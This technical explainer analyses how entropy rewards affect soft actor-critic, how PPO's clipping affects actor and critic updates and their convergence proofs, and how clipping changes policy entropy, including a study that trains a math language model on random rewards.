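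Entropy can make up a small part of the soft value or most of it, depending on the entropy coefficient $\tau$. For environment rewards between 0 and 1, Asad and colleagues bound the soft value by $(1 + \tau\ln|\mathcal{A}|)/(1-\gamma)$. With 18 actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, environment rewards can contribute at most 100, while entropy can contribute at most 2.9 at $\tau = 0.01$ and 289 at $\tau = 1$.

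Haarnoja and colleagues tested SAC by always taking the mean action, but the critic's prediction is for the stochastic policy, which samples its actions. This is another reason the prediction may differ from the test score, even when the critic is accurate about the quantity it was trained on.

### Tuning the temperature

Because the temperature matters only relative to the size of the rewards, a setting that works on one task can fail on another. Haarnoja and colleagues avoid choosing it by hand. They maximize environment return subject to a minimum average entropy $\bar H$, and treat the temperature as the multiplier that enforces the constraint. Its loss is

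$$J(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\tau\log\pi(a \mid s) - \tau\bar H\big] = \tau\,(H - \bar H),$$

whose slope in $\tau$ is $H - \bar H$. The temperature falls when the policy is more random than the target and rises when it is less random. Typically it starts high and falls during training. Yu, Zhang and Xu, whose experiments come below, report that the official code starts it at 1.

When the critic counts entropy as reward, changing the temperature $\tau$ changes the critic's target even if the environment and the policy stay the same. Suppose a task never ends, the policy's entropy stays at 0.7 per step, and $\gamma = 0.99$. Entropy then adds $0.7\tau/(1-\gamma) = 70\tau$ to every value. As the temperature falls from 1 to 0.01, that contribution falls from 70 to 0.7, so the critic's predictions have to fall by 69.3. They lag behind the temperature because only the entropy term for the next state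 uses the new temperature. The rest of the entropy contribution comes from the critic's earlier predictions, which still reflect higher temperatures.

The constraint also suggests a different reward from the one SAC uses. In the constrained problem, the reward at each step is $r + \tau(H - \bar H)$, so entropy adds to the reward only when it is above the target. SAC's critic omits $-\tau\bar H$. The derivation assumes episodes of fixed length, where the omission changes every policy's total by the same amount. When the agent's actions affect how long an episode lasts, the omission can change which policy is best.

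### The chain the agent doesn't finish

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, test what happens when SAC's critic stops counting entropy. They compare SAC with two variants, SACLite and SACZero. SACLite has entropy only in the actor's loss, so its critic predicts environment return. SACZero keeps the entropy reward but subtracts its running average, so the reward averages roughly zero. They call an entropy bonus an "entropy cost" and sometimes call an entropy reward an "entropy bonus".

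The simplest environment is a chain of five nodes, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts at node 0 and moves left or right. Each step gives a reward of −0.05 until the agent reaches node 4, which ends the episode. Actions are numbers between −1 and 1, and only those of at least 0.8 move the agent right. A uniformly random policy therefore moves right a tenth of the time and needs about 9,200 steps on average to reach node 4.

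The agent should go straight to node 4, for a total penalty of at most 0.2. But a uniform policy over a range of width 2 has entropy $-\int \pi\log\pi = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. At $\tau = 0.2$, each random step therefore earns an entropy bonus of 0.14 and a penalty of 0.05, for a net reward of about 0.09. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the soft critic's value for wandering indefinitely is about 8.9, even though the environment return is close to −5.

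Going right reliably also reduces the agent's entropy reward. To do so, the policy must keep all its probability in a range of width 0.2, where its entropy is at most $\ln 0.2 = -1.61$. Each such choice gives an entropy reward of at most −0.32, several times the size of the environment's step penalty. The soft objective therefore rewards the random actions that keep the agent in the chain and penalizes the precise ones it needs to finish.

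Yu and colleagues ran each method with nine random seeds. With the temperature fixed at 0.2, SAC made hardly any progress while its value estimates kept rising. SACLite and SACZero both learned the task. With automatic tuning, SAC eventually succeeded in every run but needed more training, and its value estimates rose too high before falling to the right level.

### Why termination matters

Entropy rewards stop when an episode ends, so they can change how soon the agent learns to end it. Suppose the entropy reward is the same amount $c$ at every step. If episodes never end, this adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every state and leaves the best policy unchanged. If episodes can end, a positive $c$ encourages the agent to delay the ending, and a negative $c$ encourages it to finish early. Reaching a time limit does not count as an ending here, because the critic still predicts value beyond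 the limit.

Yu and colleagues checked this by making node 4 an ordinary state where the agent could stay without penalty. With tuned temperatures, all three methods learned to spend the optimal 47 of 50 steps there. SAC's value estimates still fluctuated, but this did not harm the policy.

Entropy is never negative when actions are discrete, so counting it as reward can only encourage longer episodes. With continuous actions, entropy can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1. For example, a uniform policy over a range of width $w$ has entropy $\ln w$, which is negative for $w < 1$, and a Gaussian policy has negative entropy when its standard deviation is below about 0.24. Negative entropy lowers the reward at each step, which encourages ending the episode sooner.

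The sign of the entropy depends on the units of the action. If we rescale the action range from $[-1, 1]$ to $[-0.5, 0.5]$, the entropy of a uniform policy drops from 0.69 to zero, though the agent's physical behavior is identical. The incentive can also reverse during training. The usual entropy target is minus the number of action dimensions (Ball and Roberts). A policy tuned to that target starts with positive entropy, which favors survival, and ends with negative entropy, which favors finishing early, though by then the temperature may be low enough to make the second effect negligible.

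### The walker that does the splits

The chain is artificial, but Yu and colleagues saw similar behavior in a standard simulation of a two-legged robot. The robot receives 300 in total for walking to the end of a course, and a fall ends the episode with a reward of −100. The temperature started at 1 and then adjusted automatically. At the starting temperature, a uniformly random policy over the robot's four motors receives an entropy bonus of about 2.8 per step, which over a full episode of 1,600 steps would far exceed the reward for completing the course.

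After about a million training steps, the SAC robot began doing the splits on the ground. It stayed in place without falling, so most episodes ran to the time limit and kept accumulating entropy rewards. These rewards faded at around 1.2 million steps, but at 2 million, when they were very small, the robot was still struggling to recover. This may be partly because the critic was slow to forget the old entropy rewards, and partly because the policy had already become too deterministic to discover walking.

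SACLite and SACZero quickly stopped doing the splits, but SACZero did worse than SACLite on a harder course with obstacles and pits. SACZero subtracts the average entropy reward, which removes the general incentive to prolong an episode, but states where the policy acts more randomly than average still earn a positive entropy reward.

### Results on other tasks

SAC often does worse than SACLite even when episodes cannot end, so the reward for survival is not the only problem. The table gives Yu and colleagues' results on four other groups of tasks, again with nine seeds.

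| Tasks | Can the agent end an episode? | SACLite compared with SAC | SACZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch robot arm (4) | No | Much better at pushing and at pick-and-place | Matches SACLite at pushing; worse at sliding and pick-and-place |
| Locomotion (4) | In 3 of 4 | No clear overall difference | Better than SAC only on HalfCheetah |
| DeepMind control suite (8) | No | Much better on 3, almost equal on 5 | No better than SAC |
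| Safety tasks (6) | No | Learns faster; also more successful on the pushing tasks | Comparable to SACLite |

Yu and colleagues consider two explanations for the damage in tasks without endings. The first is that the average entropy reward changes as the temperature falls, so the values the critic is trying to learn keep changing. Subtracting the average, as SACZero does, should fix this, and it does on the Fetch pushing task. The second is that the entropy reward may favor particular states that have nothing to do with the task, which subtracting an average cannot fix. The control-suite results support this second explanation, since SACZero does no better than SAC there. Both effects seem to contribute to the pick-and-place results, where SACLite does best and SAC worst.

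The safety tasks require a simulated robot to reach goals or push objects while breaking a safety rule no more than once every 2,000 steps on average. The training code continually adjusts the weight of the safety penalty, so the critic's target is already changing. SAC was slower on the goal and button tasks, though its final success rates were similar. On the pushing tasks, it still broke the rule too often after 5 million steps. SACZero largely avoided these problems, so the changing average of the entropy reward looks like their main cause on these tasks.

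A high initial temperature explains some of SAC's difficulties, but lowering it does not fix them in every task. Starting at 0.1 helped SAC on the normal walking course and in a lunar-landing task, but did not remove the problem in Fetch pushing. It also made SACLite worse on the hard walking course, which seems to need a lot of early exploration. SACLite can start at a high temperature without counting entropy as reward in its critic.

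The locomotion results are evidence against the view that entropy rewards generally ruin learning. SAC made its reputation partly on these tasks, and Yu and colleagues used the settings its designers recommended. Three of the four tasks can end early, yet SAC did about as well as SACLite, probably because the reward for moving fast outweighs the entropy reward at the temperatures SAC settles on.

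Removing entropy from both losses may not matter much on these tasks either, as long as something else supplies randomness. Ball and Roberts compared SAC with TD3, which has no entropy term and adds fixed Gaussian noise to a deterministic policy. They matched the main settings and ran five seeds. Final scores were statistically indistinguishable on Ant and Walker2d, while SAC scored higher on HalfCheetah and TD3 scored higher on Hopper.

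Yu and colleagues draw attention to a hidden drawback of including entropy in the return, though they say explicitly that they are not arguing it is unnecessary. They recommend removing entropy from the critic by default, or subtracting its average when it is needed. They acknowledge that they have no theoretical explanation for why an entropy bonus alone does so well.

### The argument from robustness

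The strongest theoretical case for entropy rewards is that they can prepare a policy for changes in the environment after training. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that maximizing reward plus entropy is equivalent to maximizing reward against an adversary that can lower the rewards by a limited amount.

A single choice shows how this works. Let the adversary reduce the reward of action $a$ by $d(a)$, subject to $\sum_a e^{d(a)} \le e^{\epsilon}$. The exponential makes it expensive to take a lot from one action. Against a policy $\pi$, the most damaging choice is $d(a) = \log\pi(a) + \epsilon$, which takes the most from the action the agent picks most often. The expected reward that remains is

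$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + H(\pi) - \epsilon.$$

This is the soft objective at $\tau = 1$ minus a constant, so the policy that maximizes one also maximizes the other.

Eysenbach and Levine use an example with two actions, whose rewards are 2 and 1, and an adversary that can change those rewards within a budget of $\epsilon = \ln 2$. An agent that always picks the better action has a worst-case reward of $2 - 0.69 = 1.31$. The soft-optimal policy picks it only 73% of the time, so the adversary has no single action worth attacking. The adversary's best response makes the reward 1.62 for both actions.

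The theorem covers whole episodes and sums entropy over all steps, so it supports an entropy reward specifically. But to guarantee good performance on a reward $r$ when the environment's dynamics change, the agent has to train on a different, pessimistic reward, whereas ordinary SAC trains on $r$ itself. The pessimistic reward uses the logarithm of $r$ and adds a term for how unpredictable the next state is, which is hard to compute without a model of the environment. The protection against changed dynamics also grows with the policy's entropy, and in the experiments it required a fairly high temperature.

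An earlier result is less useful in practice, though it looks more general. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of possible reward functions, there is a single reward whose maximum-entropy policy has the best worst-case performance over that set. The proof sets this reward to $\log\pi^*$, where $\pi^*$ is that policy, so we would have to solve the robust problem before we could write down the reward.

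Eysenbach and Levine's experiments do show robust behavior. They trained a simulated arm to push a puck, then put an obstacle in its way. The SAC policy often went around it, while the TD3 policy, which always used the same route, almost always hit it. When they moved the puck mid-episode, only the agent with the highest temperature coped with large displacements. In a peg-insertion task, the SAC policy still succeeded when the hole shifted by 1.5 or 2 centimeters in the worst direction, but the policy from standard training did not. Haarnoja and colleagues likewise trained a real four-legged robot on flat ground for about two hours, after which it could handle slopes, wooden blocks and steps. They credit entropy maximization for this, but did not train a version without it for comparison.

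We can't tell from these experiments whether the critic needs to count entropy, because none includes a version with entropy only in the actor's loss. Yu and colleagues compared such a version, SACLite, with SAC on a navigation task modeled on one of Eysenbach and Levine's. The agent crosses an 8-by-8 map to a goal while avoiding two penalty zones, and the best possible return is about 10.3. After training, they added an L-shaped obstacle. Over 500 episodes, SAC averaged a return of 9.46 and SACLite 9.68.

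SAC had no visible advantage in a setting where the theory gives reason to expect one, though one map and a gap this small do not show that SACLite is more robust. SACLite also performed well when Yu and colleagues evaluated it on the adversarial rewards from the theorem. Its policy is still random, and it can still be more random in states where mistakes do little harm. That may be enough to handle the disturbances they tried.

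### When soft values mislead and when they help

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that soft values can steer the actor toward the wrong states even after training has converged. In the paper's example, actions are numbers between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other first action leads to a bad state. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 and any other action earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1.

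The agent should go to the good state and act precisely. At $\tau = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the soft values favor the bad one:

$$0.99\ln\big(0.2\,e^{1} + 1.8\,e^{-20}\big) = -0.603, \qquad 0.99\ln\big(2\,e^{-1}\big) = -0.304$$

For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum in the log-sum-exp formula. The good state's soft value falls well below the reward of 1 because only a tenth of the action range is good there. The bad state's soft value rises above −1 because the whole range is equally acceptable.

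With these values, an unrestricted soft-optimal policy would choose the bad state 57% of the time. SAC does worse because its Gaussian policy has a single peak and can't divide its probability evenly between the two halves of the range. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the policy centered on the actions that lead to the bad state and went there almost every time. PPO without an entropy bonus learned to choose the good state.

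A second critic, trained on SAC's data without the entropy term, correctly gave higher values to the actions leading to the good state. SAC's actor therefore matched its soft critic, but both ranked the actions differently from the critic that predicted environment return. Anyone who reads a soft critic's output as a prediction of return would miss this conflict.

Zhang and colleagues generalize the example into a theorem: in any problem with continuous actions, they can add states that leave the truly optimal policy unchanged but make the soft-optimal policy as bad as they like. Because they design these states for this purpose, the theorem doesn't show how often such traps occur naturally. Their robot experiments are better evidence on that. With five seeds and a fixed temperature of 0.2, SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor with realistic dynamics, and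 controlling a four-legged robot. Automatic temperature tuning helped in some of these tasks, but SAC still did not outperform PPO.

PPO and SAC differ in many ways, so this comparison alone can't show that entropy is the cause. The researchers therefore examined individual decisions. In one, the vehicle was about to leave its track. The soft critic gave the highest value to an action that would take it further off, while the plain critic, trained on the same data, gave high values to a small range of actions that would brake and steer it back. The researchers then modified SAC so that the actor used the plain critic wherever the two critics disagreed strongly. This mostly corrected the driving and flying errors, so entropy in the critic is a likely cause of the failures. They do not propose the modification as a practical algorithm, because comparing the critics across all actions is unrealistic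 with many action dimensions.

The same distortion helped on other tasks. SAC beat PPO on Hopper, on balancing a two-link arm, and on getting around a wall. At one point in Hopper training, the soft critic assigned a high value to leaning forward, a risky move that the plain critic valued less than steadier poses. The plain critic's estimate was accurate for the current policy, which could not yet exploit the lean. The agent tried it anyway and found a way of moving that earned more reward. On the wall task, PPO's policy became too deterministic before it found a way around. Entropy in the critic seems to help most when a bad move is recoverable and might lead to something better, and to hurt most when the agent has to be precise to avoid a failure it can't undo.

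Atari games provide a more direct comparison because their actions are discrete. Asad and colleagues removed entropy from the critic of discrete SAC but kept the actor's entropy term and the automatic temperature tuning. Performance improved substantially across 20 games, with five seeds each. They conclude that using the same entropy weight in the actor and the critic is the main reason discrete SAC does poorly on Atari. They also prove that methods with separate weights can converge, even when the critic's weight is zero.

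This seems to conflict with the A2C experiment in which Schulman and colleagues found no harm from counting entropy in the return. The temperature may explain the difference, since they held it at 0.01, where entropy can add only a few points to the critic's values. Discrete SAC raises the temperature as far as its entropy target requires, and the entropy in its critic can then match or exceed the game reward.

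## What does PPO's clipping leave out of the actor's update?

PPO's clipping removes a sample from the actor's policy term once training has moved the action's probability far enough in the direction set by the sign of its advantage. The critic still learns from that sample. Unlike an entropy reward, clipping adds nothing to the return the critic predicts. With exact gradients, clipping doesn't change which policies training can settle on, but it can when the data are noisy and the actor trains heavily on each small batch. On simulated robots, much of PPO's lead over older methods seems to come from other details of its code.

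### The clipped objective and its four cases

For a sample with probability ratio $\rho_t$ and estimated advantage $\hat A_t$, the policy term is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}_t = \min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit and $\epsilon$ is usually 0.2. Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, shows that this equals a simpler expression:

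$$L^{\text{CLIP}}_t = \min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \hat A_t + \epsilon|\hat A_t|\big)$$

The second quantity doesn't depend on the current policy, so the sample has no gradient once $\rho_t\hat A_t$ exceeds it. This happens when $\rho_t$ is above $1+\epsilon$ (clip-high) if the advantage is positive, or below $1-\epsilon$ (clip-low) if it is negative.

| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
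|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Contributes | Contributes | No gradient |
| Negative | No gradient | Contributes | Contributes |

Suppose an action had probability 0.50 when the agent collected the data, and training has since raised it to 0.62, a ratio of 1.24. If the advantage is +2, the two quantities in the first formula are 2.48 and 2.40. The minimum is the constant 2.40, so the sample stops contributing. If the advantage is −2, the quantities are −2.48 and −2.40. The minimum is −2.48, which depends on the ratio, so the sample keeps pushing the probability back down. This is useful because the actor needs to correct the increase in a bad action's probability.

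Schulman and colleagues took the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms so that the clipped objective would never exceed the unclipped one. However, the clipped objective has no lower bound. If the probability ratio for an action with a negative advantage rises to 5, the gradient of that action's log-probability gets five times the weight it had when the ratio was 1.

Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, treat the objective as a classification loss. The sign of the advantage labels each action as one to make more likely or less likely, and the sample's loss is

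$$|\hat A_t|\,\max\big(0,\; \epsilon - \text{sign}(\hat A_t)(\rho_t - 1)\big).$$

Suppose the clip range is 0.2 and a sample's probability ratio is 1.24. If its advantage is +2, raising the ratio further can't increase the sample's clipped objective, because the ratio is already above the upper limit of 1.2. If its advantage is −2, lowering the ratio to 0.8 would still increase the objective by 0.88. The size of the advantage scales the sample's gradient but doesn't change the ratio at which clipping sets that gradient to zero.

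### When clipping acts, and what gets past it

On fresh data every ratio is 1, so clipping affects no samples. The gradient of the ratio there is $\nabla\log\pi$, which makes PPO's first step on each batch an ordinary policy gradient step. Clipping can act only from the second step on, when the actor reuses data from a policy it has already changed. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes PPO as one A2C step followed by a series of increasingly biased ones. If an implementation took only one step per batch, it would learn the same policy with or without clipping.

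Clipping doesn't keep the ratio within the limits. A step that starts at a ratio of 1.19 can end well past 1.2, where the sample's gradient is zero and won't bring the ratio back. Updates from other samples, including those from the same state, can push it even further.

For example, take a state with a rare action of probability 0.2 and advantage +4, and a common action of probability 0.8 and advantage −1. The rare action's samples stop contributing to the gradient when its probability reaches 0.24, but the common action's samples keep contributing until its probability falls to 0.64. The rare action's probability is then 0.36, a ratio of 1.8. The clipped objective is flat as that probability rises from 0.36 to 1, so every policy in that range maximizes it. In a neural network, samples from other states can also move the ratio.

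Noise in the advantages can pull back a ratio that has gone too far, which clipping alone does not do. This happens when estimates for the same action are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, because the samples of opposite sign push the ratio back. Liu shows that for one action considered alone, the best ratio is then exactly 1.2 when the mean advantage is positive and 0.8 when it is negative, regardless of the mean's size. The action probabilities in a state must still sum to one, which can force some ratios outside the limits and makes the result sensitive to a constant added to every advantage.

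### What the critic does with the dropped samples

The critic's squared error has no such cutoff in its basic form. When clipping removes the sample with advantage +2 and ratio 1.24 from the actor's gradient, the critic's prediction still moves toward that sample's return, and any entropy bonus still applies in that state. Late in the updates on a batch, the policy term may therefore supply little of the gradient in layers the actor and critic share, with the rest coming from the value error and any bonus.

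The critic's targets come from the policy that collected the data. The update moves the actor away from that policy, so the critic has to be fitted to the new one on the next batch.

The critic also influences which samples clipping removes, because its predictions help determine the sign of the advantage. If the critic's prediction is 3 too high, a true advantage of +2 is estimated as −1. At a ratio of 1.24, clipping would have removed the sample if the estimate had been correct, but with the wrong sign the sample pushes the action's probability down.

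Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this interaction on an eight-step chain in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*. With 64 updates per batch, the interaction was nearly five times as large for a slowly learning critic as for a fast one. With 16, the policy never moved far enough for clipping to take effect.

### Old data and clipping cause separate errors

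Reusing data biases the actor's update even without clipping. An exact gradient would account for how often the current policy reaches each state and would use that policy's advantages. Döring and colleagues point out that the correction for reaching a state is the product of the ratios for all earlier actions, which can vary enormously. PPO uses only the current action's ratio and the old policy's advantages, which makes the update less noisy but no longer exact.

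We can separate this error from the one clipping adds by using the two-step example from the first section. The agent collects data with $p_1 = p_2 = 0.5$. Its expected return is $0.9\,p_1p_2$, so the slope in $p_1$ is $0.9\,p_2$. If we keep the outer discount, PPO's unclipped objective on this data is $0.45(p_1 + p_2)$ plus a constant. Its slope in $p_1$ is always 0.45, which matches the slope of the expected return at the start, when $p_2 = 0.5$.

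When both probabilities have risen to 0.6, the true slope is 0.54, but PPO's is still 0.45 because its data come from an agent that reached $s_2$ only half the time and chose well there only half the time. Reusing those data causes all of this error. At 0.6, the good action's ratio is 1.2 and the other action's is 0.8, so clipping removes every sample beyond that point. The slope then drops to zero, even though raising the probabilities further would still increase the return.

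The agent then collects new data, and every ratio returns to 1. If it trains on each batch until no sample contributes, both probabilities go from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.72 and 0.864. After that, clip-high would apply only at a probability above 1, so it no longer limits the update, and the policy approaches the optimum. Clipping has limited the policy's progress on each batch but hasn't changed the optimum it approaches.

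### What the convergence proofs establish

Döring and colleagues bound the two errors together. If $g$ is the expected clipped update and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ the parameters that collected the data, then

$$\|\nabla J(\theta) - g(\theta, \theta_{\text{old}})\| \le R\,\|\theta - \theta_{\text{old}}\|$$

for some constant $R$. The bias is zero on the first step and grows at most in proportion to how far the parameters have moved. For exact gradients, $C$ batches, $K$ steps per batch and a small enough learning rate $\eta$, this leads to

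$$\min \|\nabla J\|^2 \le \frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta C K} + \frac{1}{6}\,\eta^2 (K-1)(2K-1)R^2G^2,$$

where the minimum is over all steps, $\Delta_0$ is the initial shortfall from the best return, and $G$ bounds the size of an update. The first term shrinks as steps accumulate. The second is the cost of reusing data, which is zero for $K=1$ and grows roughly as $K^2$. Reuse helps most when the learning rate is well below its ideal value, because the extra steps make up for small ones. With the ideal rate, it can hurt. Ordinary gradient ascent on $-x^2$ can reach the top in one step, and further biased steps only make things worse.

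Döring and colleagues also prove a version for sampled data that PPO reshuffles and reuses, as real implementations do. That bound has two extra terms that more training doesn't remove, one for the noise in a finite batch and one for errors in the advantage estimates. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, log-probability gradients that are bounded and change smoothly, and a uniform limit on the advantage error, which is a strong condition for a neural critic. They also analyze a symmetric rule that drops every sample outside the limits, whatever the sign of its advantage. This rule would drop the sample with advantage −2 and ratio 1.24, which real PPO keeps.

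Su and colleagues keep PPO's actual rule and include a critic that learns alongside the actor. As the steps shrink, the batches grow and the policy changes less per batch, the gradient of the return and the critic's error both go to zero. This guarantee is the most relevant one for comparing an actor with its critic, because under these conditions clipping doesn't stop the actor from reaching a stationary point of the return (where its gradient is zero) or the critic from learning to predict that return.

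The error bound has separate terms for finite batches, policy drift and clipping. For a fixed amount of policy change, the clipping term is proportional to $(1+1/\epsilon)^2$, which is 36 at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and 121 at $\epsilon = 0.1$. A narrower clipping range discards more of the gradient, so it isn't automatically safer. These are upper limits, and the actual error may not change with $\epsilon$ in the same way.

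The conditions are demanding here too. Every action must keep some minimum probability, the critic must be able to represent the true values, and the advantages must not be normalized. The KL divergence from the data-collecting policy must also stay within a limit at every step, which clipping alone doesn't ensure.

Earlier proofs differ in how closely they follow PPO and in how strong their conclusions are. *On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip* (Jin, Li and Wang, 2024) shows that PPO approaches a stationary point of the return, up to a bias from sampling and advantage estimation, assuming only a smooth policy, bounded rewards and suitable learning rates. Using full-episode returns removes that bias, but the stationary point can still be a poor local optimum.

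Huang and colleagues prove convergence to the best policy for a modified algorithm, which first searches for better action probabilities directly and then trains a network to imitate them. The clipped loss therefore never updates the network's parameters. In their result for wide two-layer networks, the clipping range affects only a constant factor in the convergence rate.

In *Non-Asymptotic Global Convergence of PPO-Clip*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) study ordinary gradient steps on a tabular policy, with exact gradients, no critic and a KL penalty for leaving a reference policy. Forward KL averages over the reference policy's actions and becomes infinite if any of them loses all its probability. This keeps the policy away from the extremes where the objective is flat, and PPO converges to the global optimum at a linear rate. Reverse KL, the usual choice for language models, averages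 over the current policy's actions and stays finite when an action loses all its probability. For reverse KL, Liu and colleagues prove convergence only to a stationary point, unless training starts near the optimum. In both cases, the optimum may differ from the policy with the highest return because the objective includes the penalty, not because of clipping.

Their proof also allows for two errors in each step, one from clipping and one from the policy's movement since the batch began. With clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the allowance for the clipping error is 4.7 times the allowance for the error from the policy's movement.

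Other proofs avoid having to account for clipping. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) uses a KL penalty to keep the probability ratios within wide clipping limits, so clipping never occurs and the guarantee for the unclipped algorithm still holds. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) relies on the clipped and unclipped objectives having the same gradient at the start of each batch.

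### Whether clipping changes where training ends

Because of that equality at the start, PPO with exact gradients has the same stationary points with or without clipping. If the policy gradient is zero when a batch begins, the first step is zero, every ratio stays at 1, and later steps are zero as well. If the gradient isn't zero, the first step moves the policy. Clipping may still change the path the policy takes and which stationary point it reaches.

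This can fail when the data is noisy and the actor trains hard on each batch. Suppose the actor makes a single choice between a safe action that always gives a reward of 1 and a risky one that gives 20 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. The risky action's average reward is 2, so the best policy always takes it. If the actor takes it with probability $p$, an exact critic predicts $1+p$, so a win has advantage $19-p$, a loss has $-(1+p)$, and the safe action has $-p$.

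Suppose that each batch contains one sample and the actor trains on it until it stops contributing. A win then multiplies $p$ by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. A safe choice multiplies $1-p$ by 0.8. As long as $1.2p$ is below 1, the average change in $p$ is

$$-0.16\,p^2 + 0.2\,(1-p)^2,$$

which is zero at $p \approx 0.53$. The policy drifts toward that value from either side and earns about 1.53 instead of 2. The critic can predict this lower return perfectly.

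The actor fails because a huge win changes the probability no more than a small loss does. Larger batches reduce the problem because ten samples of the risky action include at least one win about 65% of the time, and one win outweighs nine losses. Smaller steps also help because the ratio stays inside the limits, so each advantage has its full effect on the update. The convergence proofs require small steps or small policy changes, and some also require large batches, so they don't conflict with this example.

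### Clipping the critic's loss

Many PPO implementations clip the critic as well. Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, give the usual form, in which $V_{\text{old}}$ is the critic's prediction from before the update:

$$\max\Big\{\big(V_\phi - y\big)^2,\; \big(\text{clip}(V_\phi,\, V_{\text{old}}-\epsilon,\, V_{\text{old}}+\epsilon) - y\big)^2\Big\}$$

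Suppose the critic's old prediction is 0.2, the target is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Once the prediction passes 0.4, the clipped squared error stays at 0.36. The loss uses the larger of the clipped and ordinary errors, which is now the clipped one, so the gradient vanishes and the prediction stops well short of the target on this batch. If other samples push the prediction below 0, the ordinary squared error applies, and its gradient pushes the prediction back up.

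Clipping the value loss changes the critic's regression, which clipping the policy term does not. The limit is in units of return, so 0.2 may be loose when returns are near 1 and very tight when they are in the hundreds. Clipping can also make large and small errors move the critic's prediction by the same amount. If returns from a state are 20 a tenth of the time and otherwise 0, ordinary regression predicts the mean, 2. With one sample per batch and training up to the limit, a clipped critic that starts at 2 moves down by 0.2 nine times as often as it moves up by 0.2, so its prediction ends up near 0. As with the actor, larger batches and smaller steps bring the prediction back to the mean.

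Clipping the critic's loss can make it mispredict return, and there is little practical reason to accept that risk. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained about 250,000 agents on simulated robots for *What Matters in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) and found that value-loss clipping hurt performance at every limit they tried.

### How much clipping contributes in practice

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, 2020) separated the effect of PPO's clipped objective from the effects of smaller features of its code, such as reward scaling, a decreasing learning rate and careful initialization of the network. They ran PPO without these features and added them to TRPO. The features explained most of PPO's gain over TRPO on simulated robots. A version of PPO that kept the features but removed clipping from the policy term scored close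 to full PPO.

Andrychowicz and colleagues were more favorable to clipping. PPO's loss did best among the policy losses they compared, and they recommend starting with a clipping limit of 0.25. The two results are compatible because clipping is a good default for reusing data, but a well-tuned learning rate can keep policy changes small without it.

Garg and colleagues suggest that clipping helps mainly by removing outliers. They removed clipping of the ratio, the value loss and the overall gradient together. With their small learning rate, the policy still stayed about as close to the data-collecting policy as it does in PPO, but performance fell. When they raised the number of passes over each batch from 10 to 20 or 30, performance fell further and training became unstable. As the policy moved away from the one that collected the data, a few samples had extreme ratios and dominated the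 gradient.

They then replaced the batch's average gradient with a robust estimate, splitting the batch into blocks, averaging each block and taking a kind of median of the results. Without any of the three clips, this method nearly matched full PPO on seven of eight robot tasks. It limits outliers without clipping any ratio, so the result supports their explanation. But they removed the clips together, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the drop in performance came from removing the ratio clip.

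PPO's clipping also leaves some outliers in place. Garg and colleagues found that the extreme advantages were mostly negative, and the clipped objective has no lower bound when the advantage is negative. When they capped the magnitude of large negative advantages, using a threshold tuned for each task, performance improved on five of the eight tasks.

Markowitz and Staley (2023), in *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization*, kept PPO's clipping but weighted the log-probability gradient of each unclipped sample by $\hat A$ instead of $\rho\hat A$. The first step on each batch is the same as PPO's. By later steps, good actions have mostly become more likely and bad ones less likely, so the new weighting takes smaller steps than PPO toward good actions and larger steps away from bad ones. With settings chosen for PPO and five seeds per task, it learned better than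 PPO on standard simulated robots and on navigation tasks with obstacles, and its policies stayed more random throughout training. Both updates are biased after the first step, so departing from the exact gradient doesn't by itself explain why PPO did worse.

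## Does clipping change the policy's entropy by itself?

Clipping can change a policy's entropy even when the rewards carry no information. In language models, equal upper and lower limits tend to reduce entropy, because the upper limit (clip-high) lowers it more than the lower limit (clip-low) raises it. Researchers mostly agree on this, but they disagree about whether clipping also explains why a language model got much better at mathematics after training on random rewards.

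Random rewards are a useful test because they make every policy equally good. The exact policy gradient is then zero everywhere, so any consistent drift in the policy must come from the algorithm and the noise in its data. A critic trained on the same rewards would learn to predict the same average everywhere, so its predictions would not reflect the drift.

### Training on coin flips

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, and the action is the next token. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this reward with a coin flip. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, sampling 16 answers per prompt with no entropy bonus or KL penalty.

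Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems. Random rewards raised its accuracy by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Rewarding answers at random with probability 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 also raised accuracy, though at different speeds. Nothing changed when the probability was zero, because every answer then gets the same reward and every advantage is zero.

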